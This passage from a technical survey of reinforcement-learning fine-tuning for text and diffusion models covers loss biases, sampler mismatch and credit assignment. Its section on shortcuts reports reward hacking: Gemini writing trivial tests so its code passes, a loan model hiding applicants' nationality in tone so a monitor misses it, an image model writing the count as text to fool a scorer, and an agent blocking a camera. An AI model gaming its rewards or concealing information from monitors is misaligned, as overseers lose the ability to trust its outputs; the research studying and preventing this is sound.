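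Raajesh and colleagues train the unmasking order and the tokens together, without a separate policy network. Their sampler draws the positions to keep at random, favoring those where the network is more confident, which gives the choice a probability that training can adjust. Compared with a version that lacks the position term, including it raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on two math and two programming benchmarks, while repeated runs varied by at most 0.2 points. The gain on GSM8K grew from 2.6 points with blocks of 32 to 4.4 without blocks, where the sampler has more positions to choose from. But removing the blocks also cut the method's accuracy from 85.9% to 63.1%, so restricting the order by hand helped far more than learning it.

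A good unmasking order cannot fix a wrong token that the sampler has already kept. *ReMaRL* (2026) therefore keeps the language model frozen and trains a policy that can also mask earlier tokens again. In the two-token example, such a policy could turn "AB" back into "A" and a mask.

### Sequence-level or step-level training?

Published scores don't show which framing is better, partly because papers report very different scores for the same method. The table gives Sudoku accuracy at 256 tokens, in percent, from three of the papers.

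| Method | Kunde and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Raajesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaDA | 6.7 | 16.2 | 27.7 |
| d1 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 32.5 |
| wd1 | 76.4 | 22.0 | 32.1 |
| *SPG* | 94.0 | – | 94.0 |
| The paper's own method | 94.3 | 84.7 | 94.9 |

One reason is that *SPG*'s 94.0 comes from prompts with three solved examples, while Kunde and colleagues' method was given none. When Oba and colleagues reran *SPG* without examples, it averaged 26.2% across the three lengths. Kunde and colleagues' narrow lead over *SPG* therefore probably understates the difference on this puzzle.

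Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers. In Ou and colleagues' Sudoku test, whole-answer ratios worked better than splitting the ELBO into tokens. But the test covers only one task and doesn't compare whole answers with actual denoising steps.

Raajesh and colleagues come closer to such a test. On GSM8K, averaged over the three lengths, *SPG* scored 82.3%. A step-based likelihood scored 82.0% without the position term and 84.7% with it, so following the denoising steps gave no advantage until the policy included the unmasking order. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the framing, because their method multiplies the step probabilities into whole-answer ratios, as GSPO does. At 128 tokens, replacing GSPO with RLOO lowered the score from 81.0% to 75.0%, twice the drop from removing the position term.

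On Countdown, ESPO averages 81.0% and Kunde and colleagues' step-level method averages 77.4%, but the step-level method scores higher on Sudoku. The two papers used different training settings, so neither result shows which framing is better. DiSPO's gains on top of *SPG* suggest that the two framings can also be combined, with one loss for the finished answer and another for the choices made while generating it.

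## Which shortcuts come from the framing rather than from the reward?

A model can learn a shortcut because its reward is flawed, or because training counts, weights or samples the steps in a way that favors some outputs over others that are just as good. We can tell these causes apart by imagining that a perfect judge replaced the reward. Shortcuts that depend on errors in the original reward would disappear, and those that come from the training procedure would remain.

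### Shortcuts from a flawed reward

**Reward hacking** raises the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted. In one of two clear cases that Black and colleagues saw with DDPO, the reward was higher for images with larger JPEG files. The model first added sharp edges and fine noise, which compress badly, and after more training it produced only noise.

The other case used prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The reward came from LLaVA, the vision-language model that described each image. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas", and LLaVA read the text as the count.

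A different framing wouldn't remove either shortcut. The expected reward is the same whether the action is a denoising step or the whole image, so a picture with misleading text scores just as well under both framings. The framing can only affect how soon training produces such a picture.

Black and colleagues had no general way to keep a model's output from deteriorating. For their example images, they picked by hand the last version of each model before this happened. They also cite evidence that a KL penalty may do no better than stopping training early.

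### GARDO's selective penalty

*GARDO* starts from the reward-tilted distribution. If the reference model produces two images equally often, their relative odds after training depend only on the difference in their rewards. When the better image gets the higher reward, a KL penalty just slows learning. The penalty is useful only when the worse image gets the higher reward, which tends to happen with images unlike those the reward model was trained on.

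The method therefore penalizes only images with suspicious rewards. For each image, it computes the share of the batch that scores lower on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that scores lower on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetics predictor. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but 30% and 40% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Penalizing roughly the 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores was enough.

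Two further changes encourage exploration. Training periodically replaces the reference with the current model, so the penalty doesn't hold the model near its starting point. Training also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, which favors good images that differ from the rest.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two training rewards, after 600 steps for legible text and 2,000 for GenEval. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

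| Training | Training reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Text, penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Text, *GARDO* | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GenEval, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GenEval, *GARDO* | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

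On the text task, the method gets nearly the full reward without lowering HPSv3. On GenEval, it avoids most of the drop in HPSv3 but still ends below the original model. The ordinary penalty's low GenEval score mainly reflects slower learning, since *Flow-GRPO* reached 0.95 with a penalty after longer training. The paper also reports gains in ImageReward and aesthetic scores, but these are weaker evidence because the method uses the same two scoring models to choose which images to penalize.

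The model also learned to count beyond its training data. After training on one to nine objects with a penalty, it drew exactly ten in 38% of attempts, compared with 28% after training without the penalty and 1% before training.

But replacing the reference risks letting the model move far from where it started. If training reached its target before each replacement, three rounds would multiply an image's probability by $e^{3r/\beta}$, as if the penalty were a third as strong. The method also needs other reward models that don't share the training reward's mistakes.

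### Dividing by length

Standard GRPO can favor long wrong answers over short ones even when the reward is always right, because it averages the loss over the tokens of each answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each of its tokens gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. The exact policy gradient gives every token the full −1, whatever the length. Among correct answers, the same averaging favors short ones.

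In some cases, training can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model gives one of three answers, and GRPO uses large groups:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Advantage divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 10% | +3 | +0.0030 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 45% | −0.33 | −0.0033 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 45% | −0.33 | −0.0003 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is −0.00135. Subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the expected update, so we can subtract this average, which gives the long wrong answer a weight of about +0.001. If each answer has its own adjustable score, training makes the long wrong answer more likely even though it never earns a reward.

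In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum answer length, and no longer divides advantages by the group's standard deviation.

They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. GSPO's gradient also contains the factor $1/n$, so the same argument applies to it.

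DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias in the loss may have caused part of the growth. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, wrote phrases such as "Wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition math with each. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, so the length bias doesn't explain all of the growth. After the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much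 shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

The bias lengthens answers more when the model fails more often. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that most samples on hard questions are wrong, which pushes the model toward longer answers until it can solve most of the questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that the bias favors short answers when training uses only correct samples and long ones when it uses only wrong samples. Its comparison of the two showed similar accuracy trends after the loss was corrected, so the length bias doesn't explain why one set of samples was more useful than the other.

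*λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a related method that gives every token in all the answers equal weight, as heuristics that can't adapt their weights to the task. It proposes learning the weights instead. "Heuristic" seems unfair to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, which follows from the policy gradient. But an unbiased gradient doesn't necessarily lead to the fastest learning, so learned weights could still help. They could also bring back a preference for a certain length.

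### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences in reward into large updates. If four images score 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799, the best one gets an advantage of +1.41. It would get the same advantage if the scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7.

*GARDO* reports that reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, so the division amplifies differences that may be meaningless. Removing it raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 on the text task and from 6.73 to 6.91 on GenEval, with almost no loss of training reward. These gains are small compared with the damage training had done. The division affects both one-step and many-step training because it happens before the advantage is assigned to any action.

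### Discounting

Discounting favors short answers even if they succeed less often. With a factor of 0.99 per token, a 10-token answer that succeeds 80% of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72, while a 100-token answer that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33. Even a 10-token guess that is right 37% of the time would be worth slightly more than the 100-token answer.

How strong this effect is depends on what counts as an action:

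| Action | 10 tokens, 80% correct | 100 tokens, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Five-token segment | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Whole answer | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The same discount factor favors the short answer when each token is an action and the long one when the whole answer is a single action. More data can't correct the preference for the short answer, because that answer is better under the token-level discounted objective.

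For an image model with a fixed number of denoising steps, discounting lowers the value of every image by the same factor, so it doesn't change which images are best. The same is true of dividing by the number of steps. Discounting does matter when the policy controls the number of steps, and Jazbec and colleagues used this to make their unmasking policy fast.

### Noise left in the image

The SDE sampler's excess noise is another shortcut that comes from the training procedure. Zou and colleagues show that it appears even with a perfect network, so better training wouldn't remove it.

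The noise affects comparisons within a group only if it lowers some scores more than others. Suppose two clean images would score 0.80 and 0.78. The first has a smooth sky, and the noise lowers its score by 0.05. The second is full of leaves, and the noise lowers its score by only 0.01. The scores become 0.75 and 0.77, so training favors the wrong image. A perfect judge of noisy images wouldn't solve this, because users get images from a sampler without this noise.

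Wang and Yu compared *Flow-GRPO*'s sampler with their Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, which keeps the noise at the intended level. They evaluated all the models without sampling noise:

| Model and training reward | Before training | SDE sampler | Wang and Yu's sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, legible text | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
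| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The gain in PickScore was about a fifth to a quarter larger with the cleaner sampler. Wang and Yu had also simplified the log-probability formula, but the same simplification didn't improve *Flow-GRPO*'s final result, so the extra gain probably comes from the sampler. *MixGRPO* (2025) adopted the sampler for the same reason, to give the reward model cleaner images to score.

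Cleaner samples don't correct a flawed reward. Wang and Yu acknowledge that their optimized images often contain too much detail, because PickScore seems to favor added texture. They left out the KL penalty in most runs to speed up training, which probably made the excess detail worse.

### Rewards from later steps

The horizon, which is part of the framing, affects which exploits training reinforces, but only a flawed reward leaves anything to exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all later rewards, so it can reinforce a step whose only use is to make a later check easier to pass.

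Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps that earn the high reward together but not separately. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, blocks the later rewards. Without discounting, the two approaches choose an action $a_k$ to maximize

$$\text{ordinary: }\ r_k+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{j>k}r_j\Big],\qquad \text{MONA: }\ r_k+r_k^{A}.$$

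The approval $r_k^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. Training with this approval is mathematically the same as ordinary training with a discount factor of 0 and the approval added to the reward. The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA,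 the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions, and accuracy was roughly the highest possible without that information.

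The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still encoded nationality in the tone.

The third setting is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both. Agents with a long horizon learned to do this, while agents trained with MONA didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, neural-network agents did this at a rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA.

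These results support the mechanism, but the researchers designed all three settings to contain a multi-step exploit. They also told the programming model to begin as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiments therefore don't show how often such exploits arise in ordinary training.

### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward, because it can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first step.

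How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the approval. If the overseer could predict the value of every action under the best policy, MONA would find that policy. With noisy approval in the grid, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but over a range of horizons it still solved the task without blocking the camera.

Heath replaced perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict intended and hacked behavior. The best run showed no hacking but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence about learned approval in general because the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the agent had little chance to learn either the task or the exploit.

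Approval based on actual outcomes can bring the exploit back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried an overseer that passed each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision model and based the reward on the result. The model learned to influence the frozen copy through tone, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

### MONA within a single answer

MONA gives no protection within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment sends a response that the model can use. A text or image with one final reward is therefore a single step, even if the training code treats it as thousands of tokens or dozens of denoising steps. MONA wouldn't stop an image model from writing "sixx" above eight turtles. In the programming setting, it also wouldn't stop the model from copying the expected test outputs into its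 code, because the model can do that entirely within the second step.

Chatbot training often already has a horizon of one step in this sense, because people rate each response separately. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

A developer could also split a single answer into steps, such as a loan summary followed by a decision. But if the original application stays in the context, the model can still use the applicant's nationality when it decides. The split helps only if the environment also deletes the application, much as Delethink deletes earlier reasoning.

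MONA would probably have serious drawbacks for mathematical reasoning. Current training reinforces a line of reasoning because it led to a correct answer, and MONA blocks that credit. Each part of the reasoning would instead need approval from a judge who hasn't seen the result. Process rewards can provide such judgments, but they don't prevent multi-step hacking if earlier steps still get credit for later rewards. Ordinary training in the programming and loan settings included scores for the first step and still produced the exploits.

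Stepwise-Flow-GRPO resembles an image version of MONA because it credits each denoising step only with its own gain. But it measures that gain with the training reward, so the step gets no independent approval. If that reward were LLaVA's count of the turtles, the first step that made the word "six" legible in the predicted image would get immediate credit.

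## What does "policy" refer to in each framing?

A policy is the distribution over actions that training adjusts, so the word changes meaning whenever the action does. At least six distributions go by this name:

| The policy is a distribution over | Training changes | Training holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | The network's token probabilities | Vocabulary, prompts, temperature, truncation |
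| Whole answers or images | The same network, through the probability of the complete output | Prompts and sampling procedure |
| The next image of a diffusion model | The mean of each denoising step | The step's noise width, the number of steps, the distribution of $x_T$ |
| The next image of a flow model | The velocity field | The amount of added noise, the step sizes, the distribution of $x_T$ |
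| The initial noise $x_T$ | A separate noise model | The entire generator |
| The positions to fill next | A separate ordering policy, or the network's own confidence | The token predictor, if it is frozen |

For text, the first two rows describe the same network in two ways, but for images the difference matters. Choi and colleagues define the policy as the distribution of finished images, while *Flow-GRPO* defines it as a single denoising step. Two models that produce the same images from different starting noise are therefore the same policy under the first definition but not under the second.

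This ambiguity also affects measurements of "the policy." In a language model, the entropy of the next-token distribution falls when the model becomes repetitive. The entropy of a denoising step depends only on the noise schedule, so it stays constant even if the model generates nearly the same image every time.

### The sampler belongs to the policy

A network alone doesn't determine a policy. Chaudhry's untrained model solved 67.3% of the problems with greedy decoding but only 42.5% at temperature 1, with identical parameters. In the earlier one-pixel example, halving the flow model's noise setting changes the next value's mean from 0.521 to 0.550 and its standard deviation from 0.221 to 0.111. The network's prediction is the same, but the policy is different. (At the optimum of the memoryless schedule, the distribution of finished images stays the same, though the individual steps still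 differ.)

Problems arise when the training code computes gradients for one policy and the sampler follows another. A common case is truncation. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, analyze training that draws tokens from such a truncated distribution $\mu$ but differentiates the full distribution $\pi_\theta$. If every sampled token has the same advantage $c$, the average update is

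$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)\big]=-c\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

This is zero when $\mu=\pi_\theta$, so a constant baseline normally adds no bias. Otherwise, a positive $c$ pulls the model toward the truncated distribution and a negative $c$ pushes it away.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and truncation removes the third. The sampler then draws the first two with probabilities 0.667 and 0.333. If every draw has an advantage of −1, the average update changes the three logits in proportion to −0.067, −0.033 and +0.1. The third token becomes more likely although the sampler never drew it, and as long as truncation excludes it, it never receives a reward that could correct this.

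GRPO's advantages average zero over the answers to a prompt, but they may not over the tokens. If a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.25. Long answers fail more often, so training tends to push probability toward the excluded tokens.

Importance ratios barely reduce the unwanted update. In the example, both remaining tokens have a ratio of 0.9, so reweighting makes the update only 10% smaller. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that 98% of the effect on entropy remained when they used exact token ratios.

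They also trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model for ten steps from a checkpoint that scored 78.7% on held-out math problems:

| Training | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, no correction | 75.3% |
| Truncated sampling, average advantage per token set to zero | 83.5% |
| Truncated sampling, gradient computed for the truncated distribution | 84.2% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 84.0% |

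Some of the improvement may be recovery from the 20 steps of uncorrected training that produced the checkpoint. But correcting the gradient also worked better in longer runs. Over 100 steps with the smaller model, setting the average advantage to zero only delayed the collapse, while computing the gradient for the truncated distribution reached 69.2%.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version of this correction in which the system records which tokens truncation kept at each position and applies the same restriction during training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) instead turns truncation off during sampling. Both remove the mismatch, but they train different policies. The DeepSeek method trains the truncated distribution and gives no direct signal about the excluded tokens, so the model probably still needs truncation when people use it.

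Wang and colleagues surveyed training software and published recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, seven used a mismatched sampler without correction.

### Two engines, two distributions

Even without truncation, the same weights can define two policies, one in the inference engine that generates text and one in the training software, because these programs differ in how they round numbers and order calculations.

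*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. It reports training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with VeXact and once with the standard engine vLLM, using one update per batch. The reward on a math competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with vLLM, but kept rising with VeXact and reached 0.534.

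The paper also measured whether updates had their intended effect. In the first ten steps of a smaller run with the standard engine, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none with VeXact. An update can therefore improve the policy in the training software without improving the one that generates the answers.

Corrections can recover most of the loss. One combination came close to the VeXact run. It weights each token by its training probability divided by its inference probability, caps this ratio, and discards answers whose total mismatch is too large.

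A fixed cap restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Suppose the training engine gives a token three times the odds that the inference engine does. If the training probability $p$ is 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. If $p$ is 0.9, the ratio is only 0.9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so a cap of 2 would affect only the unlikely token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is tighter for likely tokens.

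They tested it on three mixture-of-experts models, trained on GSM8K and evaluated on five math benchmarks. Average accuracy was higher than without correction on all three:

| Model | No correction | Fixed cap of 2 | Confidence-dependent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

On the first model, a method that ignores tokens with extreme ratios reached 34.2%, so the exact form of the cap may matter less than controlling the outliers.

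The sampler can also differ because its weights are out of date. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this lag, which grows with each update, from the engine's numerical error, which stays roughly constant. They tested both on Countdown with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, where ordinary training with a matching sampler reached 46.5%.

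A correction that works for one kind of mismatch can fail for another. Score centering subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ under the sampler at each position, which removes the pull toward the sampler or push away from it. It reached 46.5% with a low-precision sampler but 12.2% with a sampler that kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Adding importance ratios raised the latter to 32.0%.

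### Guidance changes the image policy

Classifier-free guidance combines two predictions of the same network,

$$v_{\text{guided}}=v_{\text{uncond}}+w\,(v_{\text{cond}}-v_{\text{uncond}}),$$

where $w=1$ means no guidance. Whether the policy includes this combination is up to the designer. Black and colleagues train the guided prediction. Choi and colleagues leave guidance out during training because it doubles the sampling cost and may create a mismatch between the images and the distribution whose likelihood they estimate.

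Guidance is easy to include when each denoising step is an action, because the guided prediction sets the mean of the step and the step's density can still be computed exactly. Guidance is harder to include in methods that train on noised versions of finished images. In these methods, a constant advantage has no average effect only if the old model's velocity equals the average velocity of the images it produced. A guided velocity generally doesn't meet this condition, so a constant advantage causes drift, much as it does with truncated text.

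*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) measures the effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With guidance, reward-weighted baselines stalled at a text-rendering accuracy of 0.70–0.76 and often produced blurry or illegible letters. The paper's own method, which uses a separate model to track the velocity of the sampled images, reached 0.96 on text rendering and 0.97 on GenEval.

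Leaving out guidance lowers the model's text accuracy before fine-tuning from 0.59 to 0.12, so few of the early training samples are good. But fine-tuning can make up for this, since DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval without guidance.

The guidance strength $w$ can also be an action. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) uses PPO to train a policy that chooses $w$ during sampling from a diffusion language model. The language model's parameters don't change, so "policy" here refers only to what chooses $w$, which other methods treat as a sampler setting.

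### Training only the initial noise

A second model can improve a frozen generator's output by learning which noise to give it. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for robots with a method called DSRL. Training runs the generator forward without computing gradients through it, and can use almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

In *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026), the noise policy observes the robot's situation and draws the noise $x_T$. The frozen generator turns this noise into a short sequence of movements, which the robot carries out. The system stores the situation, the noise, the total reward and the next situation, and two value networks learn from these records which noise leads to high reward. The records don't need to include the denoising steps.

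In the earlier example, the two noise values lead to the desired output g 90% and 10% of the time, so a noise policy can reach 90% by always choosing the first. It can't go higher, because the remaining failures come from random draws inside the frozen sampler. *OGPO* (2026) notes that these draws become part of the environment's transition rule. With a deterministic sampler, the policy could reach 100% by finding a noise that leads to g. If no such noise exists, only changing the generator would help.

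For images, *NoiseAR* (2025) generates the initial noise patch by patch and treats each patch as an action, so choosing the noise is also a multi-step problem.

### One robot action or several denoising steps

Suppose a robot uses a diffusion model that takes a state $s$ and generates a movement $x_0$ from noise $x_T$. "Policy" can then mean two things. In the first sense, the whole model is the policy and $x_0$ is one action. In the second, each denoising step is an action, so the policy takes $T$ actions to produce the same movement. An episode with 50 movements and 10 denoising steps per movement has a horizon of 50 in the first sense and 500 in the second.

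*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) joins the two processes in an algorithm called DPPO. The state is $(s,t,x_t)$ and the action is $x_{t-1}$. During denoising, the environment state $s$ stays the same and the reward is zero. When the model reaches $x_0$, the robot moves and receives a reward, and the environment returns a new $s$ and fresh noise.

As with images, flattening the process gives DPPO a density it can compute. When Ren and colleagues used an approximate probability of the finished movement instead, training was unstable and did not improve the pretrained model. DPPO had the strongest overall results among the fine-tuning methods they compared, although other researchers had expected the longer horizon to make policy gradients too noisy for fine-tuning.

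DPPO assigns credit mainly at the level of movements. Its value network takes only the robot's state as input, so all denoising steps of a movement share one advantage, which is weighted less for noisier steps. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the first of ten steps gets about 39% of the last step's weight. This weighting makes the gradient estimate less noisy but departs from the exact policy gradient. A separate discount for future rewards applies once per movement, so adding denoising steps doesn't discount later rewards further.

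The policy that DPPO trains differs somewhat from the one it deploys. Ren and colleagues often update only a copy of the network, which handles the last few denoising steps, while the frozen original handles the earlier ones. When they use a fast sampler, they add noise during training but none after the initial draw during evaluation. They also calculate each step's probability with a noise width of at least 0.1, even where the sampler uses less, to keep the log-probabilities from getting too large.

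*DIA* trains a second value network on $(s,t,x_t)$ to credit each denoising step with the change in value it causes. The algorithm adds the resulting advantage to DPPO's movement-level advantage. If the value estimates were exact, either advantage alone would give the same average gradient, so adding them would change only the size and noise of the update.

| Task | DPPO | *DIA* |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting an object with two arms: return | 356.1 | 438.5 |
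| Transporting an object with two arms: success | 90% | 91% |
| Assembling a lamp: return | 447.0 | 538.4 |
| Assembling a lamp: success | 35% | 47% |

On the transport task, almost all of the improvement is in the return, which fits the paper's finding that robots trained with *DIA* reach success sooner. On one of three kitchen tasks, finer credit made practically no difference.

### Bayesian inference or an agent?

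There is also disagreement about whether "policy" is the right word at all. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2022, in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, that this kind of fine-tuning updates a distribution on evidence. The reference model is the prior. Let G be the event that an answer is good, and let its probability be proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Bayes' rule then gives

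$$P(y\mid x,G)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

which is the reward-tilted distribution. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty therefore fits the model to this posterior, a standard method called variational inference.

On this reading, the penalty matters because without it the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward answers, even if those answers varied little. The penalty makes the target a full distribution that still reflects the reference model.

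The equivalence is exact for text, but treating the reward as evidence is a modeling choice because nobody observes G. Many recent reasoning runs omit the KL penalty, so their training doesn't target such a posterior. For diffusion models, a penalty on the denoising steps usually leads to a different distribution from the posterior over finished images.

Others describe the tuned model as an agent that pursues reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the term "reward" to research on animal conditioning, and decision processes to optimal control, where a system has a clear goal. Lambert and colleagues warn that some assumptions from these fields fit poorly when the reward is a model of many people's preferences. This history explains why the agent view is popular, but it isn't evidence that a tuned language model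 has goals.

The mathematics can't tell us whether a model plans, because a policy is only a conditional distribution. Even a thermostat has one. In the earlier two-token example, the best policy under a KL penalty starts with A 81% of the time because A can lead to the rewarded answer "AB". A table storing two numbers, 0.81 for choosing A first and 0.88 for choosing B after A, produces the same apparent foresight without considering the future, because the later reward already influenced those numbers during training.

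A one-step framing doesn't rule out planning. If a model compares several chess moves in its answer before choosing one, the whole comparison counts as a single action in the bandit description. The network could also compare options internally before it writes the first token. The Bayesian reading also allows planning, since a posterior over answers can favor those that contain a good plan.

When text is sampled from the current model and gets one reward at the end, the one-step and many-step framings give the same gradient on every sample. Both framings can therefore describe the same training run and the network it produces, so we can't infer from the framing whether that network plans. Finding out takes experiments on the network, such as editing the prompt to change the consequences of a later step and checking whether the model's earlier choices change without further training.
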